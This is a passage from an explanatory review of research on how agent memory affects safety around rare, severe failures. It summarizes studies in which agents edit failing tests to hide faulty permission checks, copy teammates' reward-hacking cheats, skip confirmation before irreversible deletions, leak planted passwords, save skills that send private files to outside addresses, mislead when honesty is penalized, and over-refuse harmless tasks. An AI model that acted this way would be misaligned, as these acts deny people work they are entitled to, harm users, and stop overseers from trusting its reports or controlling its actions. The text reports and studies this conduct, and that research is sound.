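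Ji and colleagues removed every failure lesson at once, so their experiment does not show which lessons were harmful. A developer might be able to keep the harmless ones. The failures were also ordinary shopping and browsing mistakes, and the experiment did not vary how rare or severe they were. In the earlier comparison, ReasoningBank did slightly better with failures than without them, so the harm may depend on the model and the memory system.

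### Showing a lesson only when a failure starts

Sentry, the system that Ji and colleagues built, keeps its playbook out of the model's input and runs alongside the agent:

1. At each step, it examines the agent's current action and its last five rounds of reasoning, action and observation.
2. If the environment cannot execute the action, Sentry asks the agent for a corrected one.
3. If the agent is stuck, or its reasoning does not fit what it has observed, Sentry diagnoses the failure and shows the agent up to five lessons from similar failures.
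4. After ten more rounds, Sentry judges whether the agent has recovered. It writes a new lesson only if the agent has.

The same language model runs the agent and makes these judgments, without seeing the task's score.

Ji and colleagues stopped all updates to one playbook and varied only at what points the agent saw it, to measure the downside of keeping lessons in view.

| When the agent saw the lessons | WebShop | Mind2Web Replay |
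|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.251 | 0.533 |
| After a matching failure | 0.364 | 0.651 |
| After a matching failure, with the whole playbook also in view throughout | 0.296 | 0.599 |

In the last two versions, the agent received the same help at the moment of failure. Keeping the playbook in view throughout cancelled more than half of the benefit on WebShop and almost half on Mind2Web Replay. The experiment did not test irrelevant text of the same length, so some of that loss may come from the longer input rather than from misleading advice.

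When Sentry could keep adding lessons, it scored 0.495 on WebShop and 0.729 on Mind2Web Replay, well above ACE. Running ACE and Sentry together raised the scores to 0.555 and 0.789, which suggests that an agent can use general advice from the start while holding back its failure lessons.

Ji and colleagues also copied the agent's state at 200 points where Sentry was about to give advice, then ran one copy with the advice and one without it. By Sentry's own judgment, 60.5% of the advised copies recovered, compared with 33.5% of the unadvised ones. The advised copy finished with a higher score in 74 pairs and a lower score in 25. Members of the research team, who did not know what Sentry had decided, agreed with 86% of its decisions about whether to step in.

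When Ji and colleagues made Sentry give advice at regular intervals, whether or not it had detected a failure, the WebShop score fell to 0.136, below the 0.170 of an agent with no help.

### Failures that leave no chance to recover

Sentry is a poor fit for irreversible disasters because it checks for symptoms such as repeated actions, stalled progress and unsupported claims. The storage agent showed none of these on night 30. Its command was valid, matched the request and ran without an error, and orders went missing only after the volume was gone.

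Mind2Web Replay is designed so that an agent stays where it was after a wrong action and can try again, which means no mistake in the test is irreversible.

Sentry also might not learn from such a disaster, because it stores a lesson only after a recovery. This requirement is sensible for ordinary failures. When Ji and colleagues removed it, the score fell by 27% on WebShop and 13% on AppWorld. But if the storage agent could not restore the deleted volume, Sentry would never write the warning.

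The system might solve the first problem by showing the warning whenever the agent is about to delete something, instead of waiting for signs of trouble. Ji and colleagues did not test such a trigger. Someone would have to identify the dangerous action in advance, and on nights with many deletions the agent would see the warning almost as often as before.

### Agents that ignore written lessons

The faithfulness study by Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents use their lessons at all. The researchers altered condensed lessons in four ways:

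- They deleted the text but left the heading that introduced it.
- They corrupted key words.
- They substituted irrelevant statements, such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion."
- They replaced the text with meaningless symbols.

The researchers also emptied raw trajectories, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with trajectories from unrelated tasks. If an agent relies on its memory, these changes should affect its results.

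Changing the trajectories in an agent's memory often affected its behavior, but changing the lessons usually made little difference. In one test, Zhao and colleagues used G-Memory, a memory that several agents share, with the model Qwen3-235B-A22B. The agents completed 78.4% of household tasks with the original memory. When a set of example trajectories was replaced with irrelevant ones, the figure fell to 47.8%. When the lessons were replaced with symbols, it was still 77.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, so it is not limited to weak models.

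ReasoningBank gives the agent only condensed lessons, so trajectories cannot crowd them out. Removing the lessons and their heading lowered success on all four groups of web tasks. But corrupting the lessons or replacing them with nonsense had little effect, and sometimes raised success slightly. The agents seem to have benefited from having a block of advice in their input, regardless of its content.

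Zhao and colleagues give three reasons why agents may not follow the lessons they keep. First, many lessons are too vague to guide a decision. Second, models give more weight to the task in progress than to retrieved advice. When the researchers estimated how much each part of the input influenced the output, condensed lessons consistently had little influence. Third, in some tasks, such as answering factual questions, the model already has enough knowledge to succeed without advice.

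These results are worrying, but they do not directly test a rare-failure lesson. If the agent ignored a warning that matters in one task out of 400, the average success rate would hardly change, just as it would hardly change if the warning were deleted. The storage agent's warning is also more specific than most of the lessons Zhao and colleagues describe, so an agent might be more likely to follow it.

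#### Lessons that lead agents astray

Agents sometimes did follow their lessons, with bad results. Zhao and colleagues examined web tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. In one, a customer asked how much money to expect back from a canceled order. A stored lesson was not to open an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent followed it, skipping a check it needed, and reported $2,126.32. Without the lesson, the agent opened the details and correctly answered $365.42.

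This helps reconcile the faithfulness study with Ji and colleagues' results, since an agent can neglect most of its lessons and still be misled by a few. Small models may be especially prone to being misled. Lessons had distracted the agent from its goal in 61% to 87% of the failures that Zhao and colleagues examined with two Qwen3 models, depending on the type of website, but in only 19% to 45% of those with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ji and colleagues tested deleting failure lessons only on a small Qwen model, so keeping them might hurt a stronger model less.

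#### Training a lesson into the model

If agents neglect written lessons, developers could store the lessons in another form. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Direction, in which an agent turns each failure into up to 24 short practice examples. The agent then uses these examples to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that it can load or remove without changing the model itself.

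On GAIA, a set of 165 research questions, the agent initially answered 38.8% correctly. With adapters, it retried the questions it had failed and reached 55.8%, which was 10.3 percentage points higher than when it read its reflections as text before retrying. The corrections also made the agent more consistent in a test of office tasks, where the share it completed in all three separate runs rose from 51.6% to 64.6%.

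Loading an adapter that did not match the task made the agent perform worse than loading none. Self-Direction therefore searches for earlier failures with similar task descriptions. Like ReasoningBank, it could miss the same danger in a different kind of task. Adapters are also as hard to inspect as any other weights. The failures in these tests were common, and the agent could usually try again.

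### The cost of keeping failed steps in view

Agents attend more to raw trajectories than to summaries, so a developer might show the storage agent the full record of its accident every night. But raw records of failure can also do harm.

In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) studied the failed actions and error messages that build up in an agent's input during a single task. They interrupted Qwen3-8B partway through household tasks in ALFWorld and inserted one to three failed steps into its history. The agent then continued from the same situation, with the same number of actions left. For comparison, they inserted neutral text of the same length.

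| Steps inserted | Change in success rate, failed steps | Change in success rate, neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.3 to −4.7 points | −0.9 to −2.3 points |
| 2 | −5.7 to −6.0 points | −3.0 to −3.8 points |
| 3 | −8.2 to −8.8 points | −5.6 to −5.9 points |

The failed steps therefore lowered the score by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than the neutral text did. With three steps, about two-thirds of the loss came from giving the model more to read. This supports the suspicion that length explains part of the harm from keeping Sentry's playbook in view.

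Deleting the latest failed step instead raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 points. Deleting two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points, but this test used a different set of interrupted tasks, and deletion also shortened the input.

The difference looks much larger in ordinary runs. Agents succeeded in 40.1% of tasks when their history contained no failed steps, and in 6.7% when failures filled at least 40% of it. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because agents make more errors on hard tasks and are also less likely to succeed at them. The experiment with inserted steps avoids this problem.

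Wang and colleagues did not test lessons from earlier tasks, and the failures they studied were invalid commands that changed nothing. A useful record of an accident might be worth including in the model's input despite the drawbacks. Still, the result is another reason to keep full records in a separate archive.

The researchers also trained agents to issue fewer invalid commands, which raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 31.2% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 41.2%. This training rewards commands that run without an error, so it would have rewarded the storage agent's disastrous deletion.

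### How a wrong lesson can outlive its deletion

A memory can also preserve mistakes. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop they call error reproduction. Suppose that the storage agent writes a rule that any volume idle for a week is safe to delete:

1. The agent follows the rule and stops checking idle volumes.
2. Most of these deletions cause no harm, so the memory bank fills with successful trajectories in which the agent did not check.
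3. An engineer notices that the rule is wrong and deletes it.
4. The agent later looks for patterns in its successful trajectories and writes the same rule again.

Deleting the rule is not enough, because the records still contain the behavior it caused. Conversely, an agent could lose a correct warning if it looks for lessons only in trajectories that do not mention the accident.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou compared four kinds of memory on household, shopping and science tasks. Three models each went through ten rounds of updates. The fourth kind of memory, Anti-Persistence, stores only trajectories and their results. When the agent needs advice, it writes some for the current task and discards it afterwards.

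| What the agent keeps | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Trajectories | 53.5% |
| Written rules and summaries | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Trajectories, with temporary advice | 59.9% |

Adding written rules to the trajectories made agents perform worse on average. Another test varied only whether the agent kept its advice for later tasks. Llama 4 Scout completed 54.7% of household tasks when it discarded the advice and 26.7% when it kept it. The stronger agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next, had a much smaller drop, from 96.0% to 92.7%.

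These results show that stored advice can do harm, but not that error reproduction caused the harm. The researchers flagged rules whose use was associated with lower success, and found that rules derived from flagged ones were usually more likely to be flagged too. They acknowledge that difficult tasks could explain this pattern even if no error passed from one rule to the next.

A smaller experiment suggests that a rule's content can matter more than the faithfulness study implies. Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 app tasks with correct skills, deliberately wrong skills or no skills. It completed 40% with the correct skills, 20% with the wrong ones and 23% with none. The gap between correct and wrong skills is about six tasks. The gap between wrong skills and none is only about one task, which is small for a sample of 30.

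#### Temporary advice and rare failures

Anti-Persistence would keep the trajectory of the storage agent's accident. Its corrective mode looks for failed trajectories and writes a warning from them. If the agent used that mode on the right night, it might find the one failure among 400 records.

However, the system mostly chooses a mode by how well each has worked on similar past tasks, minus a small penalty for the extra work of writing advice. After a long run of safe nights, every mode would have a perfect record, and the corrective mode would score slightly lower because of the penalty. The system also favors modes it has rarely tried, so it would still write a warning on some nights, but nothing in this rule makes a warning more likely when a shared volume is on the list. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou did not vary how rare or severe failures were.

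### Recorded warnings in real projects

In *Memory Isn't Learning*, the software developer Meiklejohn (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude repeating a mistake while working on an app for live music. Claude had written a feature to mark each show as live at its start time, but the code misread the dates in the database and did nothing. The next day, after an emergency fix, Claude copied the same mistake into a second feature and undid the fix in the first. Meiklejohn added a rule to the project's instructions to verify that code works when it runs. Within days, the first feature turned out to be broken again, because a later fix had not fully reached it.

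Meiklejohn counts five occurrences of the bug but describes only four. The account is a single report without logs or a comparison, and not every incident in it shows that Claude ignored a lesson. The incomplete fix seems to date from about the same time as the new rule. In another incident, Claude released code without waiting for the tests, and Meiklejohn found that it had never saved a lesson from the previous time this happened.

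Meiklejohn says that Claude's memory had not prevented any mistakes. That is hard to know, because nobody notices a mistake that a warning prevented. The instruction file had also grown to more than 500 lines, nearly all of them irrelevant to any one task, so it may have had the same drawback as a playbook that is always in view. For the date bug, Meiklejohn's project eventually added four tests that run the code against a real database and do not depend on the agent's memory.

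Larger studies provide better evidence, though none directly tests warnings about rare disasters. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) reports a run of 500 tasks in which an agent added lessons after its failures. It failed 142 times, and 115 of those failures resembled at least one later failure. More than half resembled at least five. The lessons did not prevent every repeat, but there was no run without lessons for comparison, so we don't know how many they prevented. These failures were also frequent, affecting 28.4% of tasks.

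Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) provide the most extensive evidence from real projects in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*. They collected 621 versions of the instruction files that developers write for coding agents and 6,541 code changes that agents made in 268 projects. They wrote programs to check whether the changes followed the instructions. Agents complied more often than not, but compliance split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and instructions they essentially never followed. It also differed between agents and between types of instruction.

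An overall compliance rate would therefore be a poor predictor of whether an agent will follow a particular warning. The study covers project instructions in general, not lessons from failures, and it can check only the finished code, which would not show whether the storage agent looked up a volume's users before deleting it. The agent's engineers could test that by putting a shared volume on the deletion list in a copy of the system and watching what the agent does.

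## Experiments on whether a record of success makes agents less cautious

Even if the storage agent retrieves its warning, records of safe nights in the same input could make it more willing to delete. Researchers have tested for a similar effect by giving agents memories of ordinary, harmless work and then observing how they respond to danger.

### Harmless tasks followed by harmful requests

To study safety risks, Zhao and colleagues let agents running on seven models gather experience from harmless tasks only. They then gave the agents harmful requests and measured the share that the agents carried out (the attack success rate).

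Some agents used AWM, with routines prepared in advance from 812 web tasks. Others used ReasoningBank, whose memory grew as they worked. The table gives attack success rates for five of the models on BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for browser agents. The last column shows agents that had no memory but received longer instructions.

| Model | No memory | AWM | ReasoningBank | Longer instructions |
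|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 50% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 23% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 61% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39% | 53% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 77% | 79% | 68% |

Each percentage point here is a single request, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out only six more requests with AWM. But AWM raised the rate for all seven models on BrowserART and on two other tests, one of web tasks and one of household tasks. All 21 comparisons are unlikely to have gone in the same direction by chance.

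With ReasoningBank, the rate climbed quickly at first and then levelled off, and it did not return to its starting level for any model. In a longer run with Qwen3-32B, it rose from about 52% to just over 55% in more than 800 steps. The rate may have levelled off because the agent retrieves only three entries at a time, so once the memory bank holds three close matches for a request, adding more may change little. If routine work has the same effect, the storage agent would lose most of its caution in its first few dozen nights, not steadily over 400.

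### Why harmless memories had this effect

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the longer input caused the increase by removing the lessons and padding the instructions to the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful requests, compared with 37% without memory, so length alone explains very little of the increase.

Agents became less safe when they retrieved more lessons for each task, even though every lesson was harmless. In the household test, agents that retrieved seven or nine lessons consistently did worse than those that retrieved one or three.

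Zhao and colleagues also had people read the cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In one case, the agent was asked to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. It retrieved advice to activate key components and to break a task into steps, cited both, and planned to put the burning candle in the cabinet. The advice is sensible for most chores, but Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents learn from such experience how to act but not when to refrain.

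In some cases, memory made the agent more competent rather than less cautious. It helped the agent format its plan correctly, so the agent could complete a harmful task that it would otherwise have failed. This accounted for only 5% of GPT-4o's cases on BrowserART, but for 38.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's in the household test.

The effect also doesn't depend on storing only successes, because ReasoningBank stores lessons from failures too. A lesson from a failed shopping task is still about how to complete the task. Adding failures to a memory bank may therefore not make an agent more cautious unless some of them were caused by a lack of caution.

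It is less certain that the content of the lessons was responsible. In the faithfulness study described earlier, agents often did just as well when the researchers replaced their lessons with nonsense. Perhaps any block of advice encourages an agent to go ahead. The longer instructions cannot rule this out, because they contained no memory entries. Scrambling the lessons would be a better test.

### Stored refusals and over-refusal

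A deployed agent will receive some harmful requests along with its ordinary work, so Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to the harmless ones and controlled what entered ReasoningBank's memory. One version stored only refusals of the harmful tasks, another stored only cases where the agent carried them out, and a third stored both.

With GPT-4o on web tasks, storing completed harmful tasks made the agent less and less safe. Storing refusals held the attack success rate down, even when the memory also contained completed harmful tasks. But agents with stored refusals also completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks, which suggests that they refused harmless requests because they resembled harmful ones (over-refusal). Three other models showed the same trade-off in the household test. There, agents that stored both kinds of experience were less safe than those that stored only refusals,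 but they completed more harmless tasks.

The storage agent could make the same mistake by refusing to delete unused volumes, which is another way the hot stove effect can arise.

Refusals were also far more common in this experiment than a rare-failure lesson would be. If the agent did the usual 106 harmless web tasks along with the 50 harmful ones, and each task produced one entry, about a third of its entries would be refusals. Three entries drawn at random would then include at least one refusal 69% of the time. If there were instead one warning among 400 entries, three random entries would include it only 0.75% of the time. A real search is not random, but a single warning probably would not hold back an agent as well as 50 refusals did.

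*Membrane* (2026) describes a safety memory designed to make stored cautions more precise. For each harmful request, it finds or writes a similar-looking harmless one and uses the pair to record the conditions under which the agent should go ahead. The storage agent's warning could likewise describe two volumes that had both been idle for a week, one that the live database still needed and one that nothing used. This would give the agent an example of what to look for, as well as a reason to be cautious about deleting things.

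### Repeating whatever earned a good rating

In addition to self-training, Shao and colleagues tested agents that changed only their memory. A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of software problems and wrote down strategies that had helped. With these strategies in its input, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases, the agent did not refuse, but the attack still failed.

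Another experiment gave models invented histories of past actions in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, along with the feedback each action had received. A new request followed each history, and the best-rated action was wrong for that request. In more than 60% of the 40 cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that fit the good ratings but harmed the user or the company. Without the histories, the models never did so. In one medical case, after a history in which reassurance had received good feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and breathing exercises to a user with a gunshot wound.

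Shao and colleagues wrote these histories to be misleading, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. But the medical case resembles a rare emergency after a run of routine work. The model already had the information it needed to respond correctly to a gunshot wound, but the history led it to respond differently. The experiment did not vary how rare or severe the emergencies were.

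A single event can also change an agent's behavior. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test requests after every tenth round. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before the collapse and received a high rating. It then treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. One record among dozens can therefore influence an agent, so a single warning might too. However, this record rewarded the agent for giving users what they asked for, and the finding comes from one simulation with few test requests.

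As a partial remedy, Shao and colleagues told agents to use their memories only for reference and to decide independently. This lowered the coding agent's attack success rate from 20.6% to 13.1%. In the cases with ratings, the average share of harmful choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. But the storage agent's warning is also a memory, so the same instruction could make the agent take the warning less seriously.

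### Testing an agent as its memory grows

An agent that causes more trouble over time may simply be getting harder work. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, showed this with emails from the energy company Enron in the period before its collapse. Unsafe replies piled up faster for agents with memory, but they also increased for an agent without one, because the emails themselves became more sensitive. The researchers therefore tested memory as follows:

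1. They replayed the first part of a stream of work, such as the first 200 emails, to build up the agent's memory.
2. They froze the memory and gave the agent 40 test requests, without storing its replies.
3. They gave the same requests to an agent with no memory.
4. They blamed the memory for an unsafe reply only if the reply without memory was safe and the unsafe content came from the memory.
5. They repeated the test with the same requests and a longer stretch of work.

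The experiments tested eight memory designs on the Enron emails and on simulated work at a medical practice and a university registrar's office. The rate of unsafe replies caused by memory usually rose as the memory grew. In the simulated offices, it reached 30% to 50% with designs that search widely through old material. It stayed at roughly 10% to 20% with a design that favors recent material, but that design would soon lose the storage agent's warning.

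These rates are higher than an ordinary user would see, because the researchers chose test requests that had caused problems in a pilot run. Randomly chosen requests gave lower rates but the same upward trend. The language model that judged the replies also flagged too many of them. Human reviewers confirmed its judgment on only 81 of the 161 replies it had attributed to memory.

The judge wrongly flagged about 17% of safe replies from agents with memory, compared with 5% from agents without it. False alarms may therefore have become more common as the memory grew and contributed to the trend, although Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise every rate equally and so cannot create one. Many of the real failures were mistakes such as giving one person's information to another or using an old address after someone had corrected it, rather than lapses in caution.

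#### Attention dilution and context normalization

In a second experiment, the researchers avoided the unreliable judge by planting unique fake passwords, so a program could detect every leak exactly. They used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that work directly on a user's computer and keep their memory in text files. In a typical test, the agent wrote itself a note on how to check that a service was running. When a user later asked for the check, the agent followed its note and exposed passwords.

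The tests differed only in how much other material was in the memory: none, or 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of harmless conversation with developers. Leaks became more common with the added material in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4 leaked passwords in up to two of the 20 tasks (10%) on OpenClaw and six (30%) on SecLaw. No agent pointed out the problem.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues offer two explanations:

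- **Attention dilution.** As the memory grows, the model gives less weight to safety instructions and examines its own notes less critically.
- **Context normalization.** Routine conversations about settings and services make it seem ordinary to handle passwords.

The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the added text was both long and full of routine developer work. Adding the same amount of text about cooking would help tell them apart. Zhao and colleagues found that length alone made little difference, but they added only as much text as a few lessons, probably far less than 20,000 tokens.

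Shortening the storage agent's memory should help if dilution is the cause, even if all the remaining records are of safe deletions. If normalization is the cause, the agent would need different records, such as examples of nights when it stopped to check.

### Skipping checks before irreversible actions

The danger with the storage agent is that it skips a check, not that it obeys a harmful request. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *The Memory Trap*. They gave agents small chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied that it didn't need to keep asking, and the agent saved a note about this. In a new session, they gave the agent a much higher-stakes task that called for consulting the user or running a check before doing something irreversible.

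Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped this precaution less than 1% of the time without memory, but 66% to 81% of the time with its own notes, depending on the type of task. Claude Fable 5 skipped it only about 5% of the time on tasks that called for consulting the user. Success alone did not cause the change, because these agents had permission to skip confirmation on small chores and applied it to tasks it didn't cover.

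Another of their experiments involved no such permission. Agents first repaired ten outdated software tests. Each time, the code was right, so updating the test was the correct repair. In 50 new cases, the test was then right and the code it checked was a faulty safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights. The agents should have left the failing test alone and reported the fault. The table shows how often they hid the fault by changing the test.

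| Model | No memory | Full records of the ten repairs | Agent's own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 44.7% | 78.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 0.8% | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 9.0% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 41.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 5.3% |

This is the clearest evidence that a run of real successes can make an agent less careful. All ten repairs were correct, but the notes often included a general rule, based on those repairs, to update a test whenever it disagreed with the code. A single repair was enough to make Sonnet 4.6 hide 52% of the faults. A safety filter ended 39% of Fable 5's sessions with notes, which partly explains its low rate, but the model hid the fault in only 8.7% of the others.

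The full records did little harm to four of the five models. This seems to contradict the faithfulness study, in which agents relied on raw records and often disregarded written lessons. The type of lesson may explain the difference, since many lessons in that study were vague, while the lesson "update the test" is easy to follow. Rewriting can therefore make an agent less safe by removing the conditions from either a warning or a routine.

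After 29 good nights, the storage agent might similarly have written itself a rule to delete every volume on the list. Liang and colleagues did not test whether a warning in the same memory would stop an agent from following such a rule. They also did not vary how often the dangerous cases arose or compare levels of harm.

### Copying rule-breaking that succeeded

Agents can also learn to cheat from records of each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. These figures are for one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and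 it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

Marking the cheat as a mistake helped only partly. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission and a working method, and that the reversal removes only the permission. A detailed accident record could have the same drawback if it shows an agent how to skip a check.

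The habit did not pass easily through written notes. Among new agents that received only the notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, 39% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% when the first agent had seen an empty record. Reusable skills may carry bad habits further. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, had agents save skills from a mixture of malicious and harmless tasks, then gave them only harmless tasks in a new session. Harm carried over in 15 of 21 combinations of agent and learning method. In one example, a saved routine for setting up a code project also sent a file of private settings to an outside address. In tests on one of the agents, checking skills both when the agent wrote them and when it retrieved them reduced the share of later tasks with this harm from 21.3% to 4.0%.

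In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), 13.7% of the agents that cheated after a message from a cheating teammate called cheating normal or common practice, compared with 3.4% of those that cheated when the teammate was silent. One agent told its user that it was following "the team's established practice".

### How this differs from normalization of deviance

That explanation sounds like the normalization of deviance at NASA. In both cases, a risky act seems acceptable because it worked before and did no visible harm. But NASA's engineers had evidence of danger and gradually reinterpreted it as evidence of safety. Zhao and colleagues' agents had no such evidence, because finding a product on a website or opening a cabinet breaks no safety rule. Memories of this harmless work diluted caution that came from the model's training rather than from experience, since the agents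 had never had an accident to learn from.

A single accepted example was often enough to make Vaid's agents break an explicit rule, whereas NASA's tolerance of damaged seals grew over many flights. An experiment on gradual normalization would let an agent repeatedly skip a required check without harm, then measure whether it skipped the check more readily each time.

Diluted caution is also easier to restore. The model's weights have not changed, so a developer can remove the memory and get the original model back, whereas NASA could not remove its engineers' experience of earlier flights. In one test in *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for memories that become unsafe as they develop, the attack success rate fell substantially when the researchers removed the memory. However, clearing the storage agent's memory would also delete the warning.

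Most of these experiments measured responses to harmful requests or leaks of private data, not rare accidents. Harmful requests usually contain signs of danger that a model can be trained to recognize. The storage agent's request on night 30 contained no such sign, so training might not have made the agent cautious even with an empty memory. To test for the storage agent's problem, researchers could keep the warning in the model's input, add records of 0, 10 or 100 safe nights, and put a shared volume on the deletion list. If successes outweigh the warning, the agent should check the volume less often as the number of safe nights increases.

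## Organizational countermeasures and their use in agents

Clearing an agent's memory removes its warnings about rare failures along with the misleading successes, so a developer needs ways to keep those warnings and check that they still work. Industries with few accidents have a similar problem. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022), commercial aviation has fewer accidents to learn from as flying becomes safer.

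Reason (1997), a psychologist who studied accidents, argued that organizations can build a safety culture gradually by adopting particular practices, while the sudden commitment to safety that follows a bad accident often doesn't last. This is encouraging for agents because developers can program such practices. But the studies behind the most similar agent systems did not vary how rare or severe failures were.

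### Near misses and imagined histories

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways to learn from a rare event. An organization can experience the event more richly by studying it in detail and from several points of view. It can also simulate experience by treating near misses as evidence and imagining how events could have gone differently.

The storage agent's engineers could write a rich account of the accident, covering why the volume was listed as unused and why nobody noticed the missing orders for hours. They could also construct an imagined history in which the volume held the company's backups as well, and consider what the company would have lost.

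*Learning from samples of one or fewer* warns that these methods may not produce valid knowledge, better performance or even agreement about what happened. Language models could make this worse, because they can write a hundred plausible histories in minutes, including some that could never happen. A developer would at least have to label imagined accidents so that a later rewrite does not count them as real.

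Near misses provide firmer evidence because they happened. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that industries such as nuclear power and aviation have few accidents to learn from, and describes the search for warning signs among near accidents. Suppose a volume used by the live database reaches the storage agent's deletion list once in 40 nights, but nine times out of ten the database has a spare copy and the company loses nothing. In its first 30 nights, the agent has a 53% chance of at least one such event, but only a 7% chance of an accident. Twenty agents that share records would expect 15 of these events over the same 30 nights, including one or two accidents.

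#### Reporting without punishment

Aviation learns of many near misses through confidential reports that pilots, air traffic controllers and others send to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details and, unlike the aviation regulator, cannot take away a pilot's license.

Fear of blame may affect what people learn as well as what they report. In *The lessons we (don't) learn*, Morris and Moore (2000) analyzed pilots' reports of real incidents and ran experiments with novice pilots in flight simulators. Pilots learned from a close call when they thought about how they could have made it less dangerous. They were less likely to think this way when they were accountable to superiors.

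An agent's log records what it did whether or not the agent reports a problem, so confidentiality matters less for agents. But a log doesn't label near misses. If a developer asks the agent to flag them, the flags should not lower its score, because training or selection would then favor agents that report less. In the DecepEval example, an agent gave a misleading report when honesty was penalized. It would be safer to have a separate program check, after each run, whether any deleted volume had recently served another system.

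#### Deciding which near misses matter

Airlines learn well from accidents but ignore too many near misses, according to a study led by Madsen. In a Newswise press release on the study, Madsen says that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights. Georgetown University describes one of the study's examples of normalized deviance, a Southwest Airlines flight that crashed through a metal fence at the end of a runway in Burbank, California, in 2000. The pilots had used a steep, fast approach known as a "slam dunk" landing.

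If an agent recorded every small error as a near miss, most of its runs might produce one, and the serious near misses would be hard to find. Sandman adds in *Interpreting Near Misses* that hindsight distorts the record, because people who look for earlier near misses after a serious accident almost always find some, while nobody catalogs the near misses that weren't followed by an accident. To estimate the danger, the storage agent's engineers would need to count every night when a shared volume reached the list, including the harmless ones. They could do this from complete logs.

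No one appears to have published a test of agents that record near misses as failures and pool them. DualPM comes close because it also draws failure lessons from successful tasks, but the failures in its tests were common and obvious. The main added work would be the outside check, since the storage agent can't tell from its own work that a deletion nearly caused damage.

### Preoccupation with failure

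Some organizations, such as the crews of aircraft carriers, do dangerous work with very few accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organizations. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, identified five habits that they share:

- They treat small lapses and near misses as signs of wider trouble.
- They distrust simple explanations.
- They pay close attention to what is happening at the moment.
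- They prepare to recover from surprises.
- They let whoever knows most about a problem make the decision, whatever that person's rank.

These organizations also reward people for admitting mistakes. One sailor received a commendation for reporting a lost tool, even though the report grounded every aircraft. The University of Michigan's *Managing the Unexpected* advises businesses to encourage error reports, because a lapse in one place may point to a weakness in another.

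Weick and colleagues cite a study in which better-led nursing units reported more errors because their staff were more open about them. A developer who retires the agents with the most recorded failures could therefore be discarding the best records of failure.

There are reasons to doubt how much these habits achieve. Much of the research consists of case studies of organizations with good safety records, so it cannot show whether organizations that suffered disasters had the same habits. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the structure of some systems makes accidents hard to avoid, because their parts interact in complex ways and trouble spreads quickly. Weick and colleagues respond that attentive people can understand more of this complexity and interrupt the spread.

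Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work* notes that people in these organizations "assume that each day will be a bad day", but that this state is hard to sustain. Software has an advantage because a program can run the same check on night 401 as on night 31, as long as nobody removes the check.

#### Ranking lessons by harm

A developer could give an agent a simple form of this habit by ranking its lessons by frequency multiplied by harm. Suppose the storage agent has misnamed a log file on 40 of its 400 nights, wasting a minute each time, and has had one accident that did harm equivalent to 10,000 minutes of work. By frequency alone, the lesson about file names scores 40 times higher than the warning about the accident. By frequency multiplied by harm, the warning scores 250 times higher, because the accident averages 25 lost minutes per night and the misnamed files average 0.1. Even if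 the agent reached night 4,000 without another accident, the warning would still score 25 times higher.

The ranking depends on a reasonable estimate of the harm. A model that writes its own lessons might rate all of them as critical, which would make the ranking useless. FadeMem's tests of importance weighting did not include failure lessons, and ranking such lessons by the harm they prevent seems to be untested.

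#### Checking a lesson against its source

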